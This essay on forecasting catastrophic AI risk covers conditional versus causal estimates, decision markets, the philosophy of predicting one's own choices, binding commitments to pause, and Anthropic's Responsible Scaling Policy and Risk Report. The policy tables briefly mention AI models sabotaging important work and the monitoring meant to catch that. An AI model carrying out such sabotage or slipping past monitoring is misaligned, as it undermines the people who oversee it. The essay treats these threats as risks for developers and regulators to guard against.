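A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, comes closer to asking about causes. In May and June 2026, experts gave some of their estimates under specific scenarios for AI progress. The institute says this "partially" identifies the extra risk from rapid progress. That caution is sensible because a world with rapid progress may also have laxer companies or weaker laws.

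### Markets that advise on decisions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a 12% chance. A conditional market works the same way, except that everyone gets their money back if a stated condition isn't met. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise on decisions. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, compare the price of a contract on war if the United States moves its troops with the price if it doesn't. He uses the name "futarchy" for a government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies.

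If traders in the treaty example were perfectly informed about the odds, a contract on catastrophe would cost 18.7 cents with a treaty and 12.2 cents without. A government that followed these prices would reject a treaty that halves the risk. (A real market would have to use a catastrophe that leaves somebody alive to collect.)

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), describes real prediction market prices that implied an 18% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. A no-fly zone could lead to war with Russia, which is the obvious explanation for the gap. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to do other dangerous things. The prices don't show how much of the gap comes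 from each.

Hanson's 2002 slides already list this problem, under the name "decision selection bias". In his later post *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that it arises only if the decision-makers use information that the prices don't contain. He would therefore let the market make the decision, or let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in it. He also thinks that serious distortions are rare. That may be true of decisions in general, but there is reason to expect one here, because the danger that alarms governments is also the one the market is meant to price.

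In 2025 Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the market decide doesn't help. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After a week of trading, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads and refunds bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other people discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund, and if they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win.

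Bolton Bailey tested this on Manifold, a prediction site, using a market in which coin B's true nature would be revealed 24 hours before closing. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the site, traders soon bid coin B up to 90%. This is good evidence that traders understand the incentive, but we can't infer how large the problem is in ordinary use from a market built to demonstrate it.

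Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased. He blames the bias on new information that arrives after people set the prices but before somebody decides. His solution is to run a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. For a treaty, that would mean a market on the morning of each vote. This would deal with public information, but governments would also have to let officials bet using secret intelligence about AI, which few would allow.

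The newsletter supports Hanson and compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a fault people can design around. It also describes a second experiment, in which Manifold's traders used conditional markets to choose their moves at rock-paper-scissors and beat a single opponent 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is hardly any evidence that the markets helped.

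Changing the payouts cannot solve the problem either. Dynomight proves that if a market refunds all bets whenever the final price is too low, no payout rule will make traders always bid what they believe. Two traders might agree about every case where the bets stand and disagree only about cases where they get refunds. They expect the same payout, so they will pay the same price, even though they disagree about how likely the event is overall.

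One reply to *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the highest price may still mark the best option. Its example is a market on cancer treatments, one of which is amputating the patient's left leg. There is a 1% chance that tests will show amputation to be the best treatment. Traders can safely bid up its price while nobody expects the operation to happen, because they will get their money back unless the tests show that result. But if the price rose so high that the patient might lose the leg even without that result, traders could lose money and would sell. On this view, the least trustworthy prices are for policies that nobody expects to pass, which would currently include a strict AI treaty.

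### Deciding at random

Random decisions are the surest remedy, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the danger. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker is free to choose, with the prices as advice. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss settles the decision. Traders in the treaty example would then care only about the cases the coin decides, and the prices would be 9.25 cents and 18.5 cents.

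*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* recommends making only one in a thousand decisions at random. Traders would then rarely be paid for their research, so a sponsor who wanted to spend $10,000 on attracting them would have to offer $10 million. The post suggests that an insurer could cover the $10 million for slightly more than $10,000.

With the treaty's numbers, the extra danger would be small. Tossing a coin to decide whether to have the treaty carries an average risk of 13.9%, which is 4.6 points more than imposing it, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a coin toss adds less than 0.005 points. Making the promise credible is harder. Traders would have to believe that dozens of governments would abandon a treaty they wanted because a coin came up tails. One commenter points out that the method works only for people who agree to it, and that nobody can make somebody else's decision random.

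Smaller decisions suit the method better. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether scientific results would hold up if the studies were repeated. Each study might have a 5% chance of being repeated, and winning bets on it would pay 20 times as much to make up for the 95% chance that it isn't. The choice doesn't have to be completely random, either. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) cites work showing that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward dishonest forecasts, while choosing that option with very high probability can reward honest ones.

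Hanson has proposed a more limited version, in which a government randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A commenter asks whether bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the treaty example suggests that they would. If a lottery blocked 5% of the treaties that would have passed, the risk without a treaty would rise only from 12.2% to 12.6%, because governments would still have chosen not to have a treaty in nearly all the cases without one. But if bets stood only when the lottery had blocked the treaty, the price would be 37.4 cents, twice the 18.7 cents for a treaty that passes, so traders could see that the treaty halves the risk.

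### Which figure should guide action?

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision-maker should ever use the first pair of figures. In evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on how good the news of it would be, so the relevant probability is P(C | act). In causal decision theory, it depends only on what the act would cause, so the relevant probability is P(C | do(act)). *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* lists Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 post *Futarchy implements evidential decision theory* among earlier discussions of the problem with conditional markets.

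Evidential decision theory can still recommend the treaty to a government, even though outside forecasters put the risk at 18.7% if it signs and 12.2% if it doesn't. A government usually knows more than those forecasters, including its own reasons for wanting to sign. If its advisers have already told it that the danger is severe, its signature is no further evidence of danger. Evidential and causal decision theory then both compare a 25% risk with the treaty to a 50% risk without it, and both recommend signing. As a commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* notes, the two theories agree about everyday decisions, whereas conditional and causal markets can differ even there.

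Evidential and causal decision theory disagree when an act is evidence of something that the agent can neither affect nor learn in advance. Suppose two rival governments think so alike that they nearly always make the same choice, and each must decide whether to show restraint before seeing what the other does. One government's restraint wouldn't cause the other's, but it would be strong evidence of it. Evidential decision theory counts that evidence as a reason for restraint, and causal decision theory doesn't. A developer faces a related puzzle if its choice to release a model is evidence of how careful it is.

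Most policy questions can be answered without settling the dispute. A legislature that asks outsiders for advice wants to know what its law would do, so the outsiders should give it the causal figures, whichever theory it prefers.

### How to ask about an intervention

Small changes of wording decide which figure a forecaster should give.

| Question | What a careful forecaster would answer |
|---|---|
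| How likely is a catastrophe by 2050 if a treaty passes by 2030? | The risk given news of a treaty, 18.7% in the example |
| Suppose this treaty came into force tomorrow, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. How likely is a catastrophe by 2050? | The risk if somebody imposes the treaty, 9.25% |
| How likely is it that the danger is severe? How likely is a catastrophe with and without the treaty if it is severe, and if it is mild? | The parts from which an analyst can calculate either figure |

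The earlier Delphi survey asked experts to assume "pragmatic mitigations" without specifying why they would be adopted. An expert who imagined governments acting because AI had become frightening could reasonably have estimated a higher risk than one who imagined them acting right away.

The last set of questions in the table lets a critic see where each number comes from. But the cases have to capture everything that affects both the treaty's chances and the risk, such as how cautious companies are. They must also leave out anything the treaty changes, such as whether developers pass their safety tests.

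A treaty that takes effect tomorrow for no reason is also strange to imagine. Real treaties have supporters, and governments may obey them partly because the public is alarmed. Without that alarm, governments might cheat, so an imposed treaty could work less well than one they had chosen. A president can only propose a treaty, so he or she would learn more from asking how likely a catastrophe is if the proposal is made next month.

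Experts may forecast a policy's effects poorly even when the question is well worded. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports how 280 experts from the United States and Pakistan predicted the results of a trial in Pakistan, which used communications technology to make politicians more responsive to citizens. Because the trial was randomised, the question was clearly about an intervention. The experts' forecasts were inaccurate even though the programme was real. People forecasting the effects of an imagined AI treaty have no trial results to compare with their predictions.

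## Can a developer forecast its own decisions?

When a developer estimates the risk from its next model, it has to make assumptions about its own behaviour. For example, a hypothetical company is deciding whether to train a very capable model. It plans to test the model during training and says it would pause if the results were bad.

| What the company does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Trains the model and pauses if the test results are bad | 2% |
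| Trains the model and carries on whatever the results | 10% |
| Does not train the model | 5% |

The risk is 5% even without the model because rivals are training their own. A well-tested model would help people defend against the rivals' models. The first two figures already include the chance that the tests go well.

If the pause is the company's own choice, it can choose the first row, train the model and report a risk of 2%. But suppose its staff have seen how it behaves under commercial pressure and think it is only 30% likely to pause when the time comes. The risk from training is then:

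0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%

On that figure the company should not train, because the risk without the model is only 5%. Training is safer only if the chance of a pause is above 62.5%. So the company needs to know whether it may treat its own conduct as something to predict. Philosophers have argued about a version of that question since the 1970s.

### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, thought almost anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things they can do or not do as they please. Isaac Levi agreed and coined the view's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". The claim applies only to the person deciding, while she is deciding, so other people can still predict her choice.

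One argument for it relies on bets. Suppose a woman would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Many theorists would say that her probability of rain is therefore 70%. The method breaks down when the bet is about her own act, as an example from Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, makes clear (the dollar signs are added):

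1. She can do A or B. She prefers B, and would need a gain of more than $4 to switch to A.
2. Somebody offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she does A. She can take it, do A and gain $5, so she accepts.
3. A second bet costs $4 and pays $6. The odds are the same, but the gain is only $2, so she refuses it and does B.
4. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on the gain and not on the odds.
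5. If having a probability means being willing to bet at certain odds, she has no probability of doing A.

Levi's version starts with someone who prefers A to B. She would pay up to the full prize for a bet that she will choose A, because she can make sure she wins, so by the betting test she is certain to choose A. But Levi holds that an option is not open to someone who is certain not to take it. Only the best option would then be open, and rules of rational choice would have no options to exclude. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007), he says he considers such probabilities useless to the person deliberating, though not contradictory in themselves.

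Rabinowicz replies that she might take the bet and then fail to do A. He compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who would happily change lanes and accelerate but shouldn't accelerate if he might not change lanes. Levi answers that someone with such doubts doesn't control whether she does A, so she is predicting rather than deliberating.

A simpler reply is that bets are a poor measure of the probabilities people assign to their own actions. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. The bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz comes to much the same conclusion, which seems right. The bet's effect doesn't show that there was no probability before it was offered.

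### The argument from freedom

Another argument is about what it means to act freely. Hájek takes this version from Jennie Louise, who discusses it without clearly endorsing it:

1. When I deliberate about an act, I assume that it is up to me.
2. When I predict the act, I treat myself as an object moved by causes outside my control.
3. I can't coherently assume both at once.
4. So I can't predict an act while I am deliberating about it.

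Hájek rejects the second step because it would mean that a woman's friends could not predict what she will order at dinner without denying that she is free. They can predict her order by imagining her reasons, and so can she. Before she has decided, she can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol.

Still, deciding differs from predicting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) observes that a decision also gives you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for acting and not on evidence of what is likely. James Joyce, who thinks people can assign probabilities to their own acts, explains the difference by arguing that as someone comes to see an option as better, she grows more confident that she will choose it, and that confidence makes her more likely to do so. While deliberating, she may therefore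 ignore evidence about what she usually does. He agrees with those who reject such probabilities that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, and Levi doesn't.

Spohn has another argument that holds up better as practical advice. He points out that the probability of an act plays no part in choosing it. To decide whether to train, the company in the example compares 7.6% with 5%, and neither figure depends on how likely it is to train. An outsider who thinks it 80% likely to train would put the overall risk at:

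0.8 × 7.6% + 0.2 × 5% = 7.08%

The board can't use that number to decide anything. Spohn also notes that anyone who knows the overall figure and the two conditional ones can calculate the probability of the act, which here is (7.08 − 5) ÷ (7.6 − 5), or 80%. If the board shouldn't assign a probability to training, then it shouldn't have an overall estimate of catastrophe either, at least until it has decided. This result is strange, and Rabinowicz would say that having the extra number is harmless. But a board voting on whether to train can safely leave its p(doom) out of the discussion.

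### Acts that come later

The board is deciding today whether to train, and it will decide whether to pause when the test results arrive. Most people in this debate agree that a later act can have a probability. Joyce says that the freedom to ignore evidence doesn't extend to acts that will result from future deliberation. Levi says that a person can predict his own later choices the same way he predicts other people's. Liu and Price quote a footnote from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey allows people to ask of their own future conduct, "Shall I be able to keep it up?" Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues that Spohn's principle is best read as covering only acts that a person can perform now.

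Spohn himself was more reluctant. He imagined saying that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He took this to mean that wearing shorts was unlikely to be the best thing to do, since that would require warm weather, a change in fashion, or an offer of 1,000 marks. He didn't consider it a true probability of an act.

That translation works for shorts because Spohn can trust himself to do whatever turns out to be best, but it fails for the company. On his reading, a 30% chance of pausing would be a 30% chance that pausing turns out to be best. The staff are worried that pausing will be best and the company won't pause.

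Levi's view also conflicts with Savage's advice to treat a chain of decisions, such as "train, then pause if the results are bad", as a single act. Levi denies that choosing a plan is equivalent to making each choice as it comes, because the later options aren't available at the time of the first choice. When the board chooses to train, it can only expect, hope or arrange that somebody will later choose to pause.

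The gap between intention and action is wider for an organisation than for a person. Someone who intends to stop drinking after one glass is still the same person after finishing it. By the time a company's test results arrive, it may have a different chief executive and board, new investors who want their money back, and a rival about to release a similar model, and the engineers who argued for the pause may have left.

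A pause also consists of many separate acts. Staff have to run the tests properly and report bad results, managers have to believe them, the board has to stop the work, and nobody may quietly restart it. Spohn's principle covers only what the decision-maker completely controls. He says that even walking somewhere stops counting as an act once the analyst considers each step, because the walker may then assign the whole walk different probabilities depending on how the steps go. By that standard, a corporate pause isn't an act either.

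Hájek finds the ban on self-prediction especially implausible for groups, which make decisions but have no inner experience of making them. A company can also have its forecasters estimate how likely the board is to pause while the board is still debating it. Even Levi could not object to this, because the forecasters are predicting someone else's choice.

The board may react to the forecast, as voters may react to a gloomy forecast about regulation. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes an extreme case, a rebel called Bob who does the opposite of whatever he sees predicted. Few boards are that contrary, but one that is ashamed of having only a 30% chance of pausing might act to make a pause more likely. The forecasters would then need a new figure, but the first would still have been worth producing.

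### Professor Procrastinate

A decision-maker who can foresee her own failings still has to decide what to do about them. The standard example comes from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In the version presented in Chung's *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (2019), a professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, so the book would get no review, which is the worst outcome. The company's options rank in the same order.

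| | Professor Procrastinate | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Accept and write the review | Train, and pause on bad results (2%) |
| Second best | Decline | Do not train (5%) |
| Worst | Accept and never write it | Train, and carry on regardless (10%) |

*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the dispute over such cases, which is about whether the way a person would freely act helps determine what that person ought to do. Actualists judge an option by what would happen if the person took it, including what the person would do afterwards, so they say Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists judge it by the best the person could do afterwards, so they say Procrastinate ought to accept, because he is able to write the review.

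The professor would certainly fail to write, whereas the company has a 30% chance of pausing. An actualist must therefore average over what the company might do, and so arrives at the 7.6% and advises the company not to train. A possibilist uses the 2% and advises the company to train and then pause.

Actualism seems to contradict itself. It implies that Procrastinate ought to decline, but also that he ought to accept and write the review, since that is the best thing he can do. He can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to do.

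*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage that also separates the question of how to value an option from the question of which options to compare. "Should we train?" requires comparing 7.6% with 5%, and the answer is no. "Should we train and pause on bad results?" requires comparing 2% with the figures for all the other options, and the answer is yes. The company could honestly give either answer, but a minister who took the second answer as a reply to the first question would approve the training run.

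Critics say that actualism excuses people's vices, and Timmerman and Cohen object that it lets people avoid taking on moral obligations. Procrastinate gets out of writing the review because he is lazy, while an equally qualified colleague with better habits would have to write it. In the company's case, the result is at least cautious, because the company doesn't train the model if it can't trust itself.

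The excuse can also favor the more dangerous choice. Suppose the company predicts that if it didn't train, it would sell its computing power to a reckless rival, raising the risk of not training from 5% to 12%. Training, at 7.6%, then looks safer, but only because of a sale the company could refuse to make. An actualist can reply that the company ought neither to train nor to sell, but a board that asks only whether to train will never consider that option.

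*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people may sometimes use predictions of their own behaviour when deciding what to do, but that the standards for an ideally rational and strong-willed person still matter somewhat for everyone else. On this view, a company that doesn't train a model because it predicts that it wouldn't pause is responding sensibly to its own fault, but still has a reason to correct it.

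Possibilism has the opposite problem, because following it can lead to disaster. Procrastinate follows it and accepts, and nobody reviews the book. The company trains because it could pause, and the world faces a risk of 7.6% when it might have faced 5%. This is the more serious objection when most of the harm would fall on other people, because knowing that the company could have stopped would be little comfort to them.

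Some philosophers ask instead whether a decision made now would secure the later act. In Cohen and Timmerman's example in *Probabilism*, a set of acts is "securable" for a woman called Stella if she can now form an intention that would lead her to perform all of them. If she would later do something else no matter what she intends now, the set isn't securable and she has no obligation to perform it. The company can apply the same test by asking what would happen if its board voted today to pause if results are bad. If the staff already took such a vote into account in their 30% estimate, the pause isn't securable by voting.

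### Making the pause binding

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, retold in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), shows why it is hard to settle a later act by intending it. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight, so it seems you can't form the intention.

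Spohn thinks you can, because he takes being truly decided to include refusing to reconsider. Someone who decides that way tonight gets the money, and tomorrow drinks the toxin without thinking about it again.

A company that wants permission to train is in a similar position. A sincere plan to pause wins regulators' trust now, while the losses from pausing come later. Unlike the person with the toxin, the company will still have a good reason to keep to its plan, but the reason may not be strong enough. A person may be able to refuse to reconsider, but a board can't refuse on behalf of its successors, so it needs an arrangement that would be hard for them to undo.

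A developer could, for example, deposit money that it would lose if it failed to pause. If continuing were worth $2 billion to the developer, a $1 billion deposit would not stop managers who cared only about profit, but a $3 billion deposit would, provided they expected to lose it if they continued. The developer could also give an outside body control of the computers, with instructions to shut them down if the results were bad. The table gives invented probabilities for these measures.

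| What the company does before training | Chance that it pauses on bad results | Risk from training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 7.6% |
| Makes a public promise | 40% | 6.8% |
| Deposits $3 billion, which it might recover in court | 70% | 4.4% |
| Gives an outside body control of the computers | 95% | 2.4% |

The promise lowers the risk, but only the deposit and the outside control bring it below the 5% that the world faces without the model. The board can sign a contract today, so "sign and train" is an option, unlike "train and pause", which required a pause that the board can't carry out today.

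A commitment replaces a prediction about the company's own decisions with a condition that readers can check. "2% if we pause" depends on what future managers decide, unless the company has bound itself in advance. Once it has, it can say "2% if the outside body shuts us down on bad results", and readers can examine the contract and ask who controls the shutdown. They still have to allow for the chance that the arrangement fails, so the last row shows 2.4% rather than 2%.

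The contract must define a bad result in advance. Otherwise the company could keep its word without ever pausing, by deciding that no result was bad enough. A strict definition may force a long pause over a false alarm, and a board that signs has to accept that risk. A policy the company can rewrite whenever it likes is closer to the promise in the second row.

### What an outside reader should use

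Nobody in the philosophical dispute gives an outsider a reason to adopt the company's 2%. Spohn and Levi object only to people assigning probabilities to their own choices while making them. A regulator or an insurer can forecast the company's pause like any other event. A regulator who thinks the company is only 20% likely to pause should put the risk from training at 8.4%.

An outside forecaster should estimate how likely a company is to keep its pledge to pause, even if the company is sincere and has every right to regard the pause as its own choice. Suppose a chief executive with full authority has received bad results and is deciding that evening whether to pause. She should ask whether pausing is right, and her record of giving in to pressure is no reason to give in again. Her insurer, however, should estimate how likely she is to give in.

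A binding commitment changes the outsider's estimate of the risk, but she still has to judge how likely the outside body is to act. If she thinks the probability is 95%, her estimate is 2.4%, the same as the company's. If she has seen similar bodies fail to act and thinks 80% is more accurate, her estimate is 3.6%.

The company's forecast of its own decisions is still useful evidence. Hájek points out that people usually know more than onlookers do about what they will choose, and a company likewise knows its own finances and how its managers talk about the tests in private. But it also has a motive to make itself look good. A regulator should therefore ask for the 2%, the 10% and the 30% separately. If she distrusts the 30%, she can replace it with her own figure without redoing the technical work behind the other two.

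Once the results arrive, a regulator with the power to order the pause can treat it as her own choice. But if she is deciding today whether to let the company train, the order is also a future decision, and she has to estimate how likely her agency is to give it.

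## What do developers' published risk estimates hold fixed?

Developers seldom publish separate figures for the risk if their safeguards work, the risk if the safeguards fail, and the chance that they fail. Anthropic's public assessments are unusually detailed, but they rate dangers in words such as "very low". These ratings depend on assumptions about safeguards, staff, later decisions and rivals.

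### One developer, several honest figures

A hypothetical developer is deciding whether to go ahead with a new generation of models. The models have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer's planned safeguards hold and a 10% chance if they don't. There is a 25% chance that the safeguards don't hold. Rivals' models have a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer goes ahead and a 13% chance if it stops, because the rivals would then take over its customers. For simplicity, at most one of these catastrophes can happen, so their probabilities can be added.

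| What the developer reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from its own models if safeguards hold | | 4% |
| Risk from its own models, allowing for lapses | 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 10% | 5.5% |
| Total risk if it goes ahead | 5.5% + 12% | 17.5% |
| Marginal risk if safeguards hold | (4% + 12%) − 13% | 3 points |
| Marginal risk if safeguards hold and stopping would raise rivals' risk to 18% | (4% + 12%) − 18% | −2 points |

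The 4% is a residual risk, meaning the risk that remains assuming the stated safeguards are in place. Total risk is the probability of a catastrophe from any developer's models. Marginal risk is the total risk if this developer proceeds minus the total risk if it does not.

The developer's insurer needs the 5.5%, and a citizen wondering how worried to be needs the 17.5%. A board deciding whether to stop needs the margin, but it should allow for lapses too. That raises the margin from 3 points to 4.5, or from −2 to −0.5. In the second case, going ahead is safer than stopping only if the chance of a lapse, s, is below one in three:

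4% + 6% × s + 12% < 18%, so s < 1/3

A company's claim to make the world safer by carrying on can therefore depend on how reliably its own staff follow procedures.

The margin also depends on what "stopping" means. A developer could stop selling new models but keep using them internally, stop training them, or close down, and rivals might react differently to each. Amodei writes that the idea behind Anthropic was to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company didn't exist. He expected other companies to adopt its safety techniques and copy its responsible practices. In the terms used here, he predicted a negative marginal risk. But his comparison is with a world that never had Anthropic, so the board can't infer from it what would happen if the company stopped now, after rivals have had years to learn from it. He also accepts that being ahead accelerates the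 field, which in the example would increase the rivals' 12%.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI commentary, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July, and a web page it updated on 2 December still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

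The table summarises the two sets of measures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). "ASL-3 protections" are the company's existing filters, access controls and security measures.

| When AI could… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
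| Replace the rare experts needed to make new kinds of such weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security close to RAND's Security Level 4 |
| Sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe much likelier | Publish what its models can and tend to do, how it monitors them, and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
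| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, test alignment, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's plans are mostly choices, such as keeping logs and publishing reports. Its recommendations for the industry are mostly results, such as models without dangerous goals, which also depend on unknown facts. Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in safety practices, and says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. Anyone who estimates the risk "given that Anthropic follows its policy" should therefore not assume that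 it meets the recommended standard.

An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
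| There is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitments to delay don't cover a close race with one careless rival. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that Anthropic will have a clear lead and a 15% chance that all its competitors will be demonstrably careful. The commitments would then cover a quarter of the possibilities, and the forecaster would have to predict what the company would do in the rest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which is a much weaker commitment.

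The commitment to match careful competitors could also leave companies waiting for one another. If every developer made the same commitment, strong safety practices could spread once they all had evidence of them, but weak practices could also persist because nobody had evidence of anything better. Developers' expectations would then determine the outcome, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's race model.

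### Why the promise to pause went

Anthropic appeared to promise more in its old policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, this commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

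The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The new policy also depends on rivals' conduct, but it starts with weaker commitments than the old one and can become stronger in response to what rivals do.

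Anthropic's main reason for the change is that no single company controls the overall risk. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund summarise further reasons given by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Some of the strongest security standards aren't currently achievable, and sufficient regulation looks unlikely. In his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it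 might if other developers did not follow similar rules. But he concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

Events that February show why the incentive mattered. One threshold in the old policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes that on 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a more demanding one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage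 by Opus 4.6, though, without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and doubt that a report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high but defends a release would cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting the new policy's transparency. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. If Anthropic believes companies can't solve the problem separately, they think it should press harder for regulation.

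They eventually came to a more favourable view by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He describes the change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if it would be dangerous, and treats it as a matter of trust.

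Both reactions are reasonable, because a promise to pause both predicts what a company will do and gives it a reason to do it. The old promise may have been misleading as a prediction, and Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. But breaking a public promise can harm the company, which gives it some reason to keep the promise. Dropping the promise probably made Anthropic's description of itself more accurate and a pause less likely.

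### What a Risk Report takes for granted

The new policy requires Anthropic to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats Anthropic considers, the evidence about its models and the safeguards in place. It must also assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Later reports must mention important departures from the practices described in earlier ones.

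The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), gave four ratings, mostly for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

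The company also distinguished between "marginal" risk, meaning the risk its systems add to that from other developers, and "absolute" risk, meaning the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Absolute risk in this sense is different from both the 4% and the 17.5% in the example. If rivals are more careless than Anthropic, it understates the industry's actual risk. Version 3.4 of the policy also uses "absolute risk" in a second sense, for what remains of a threat after Anthropic's own safeguards.

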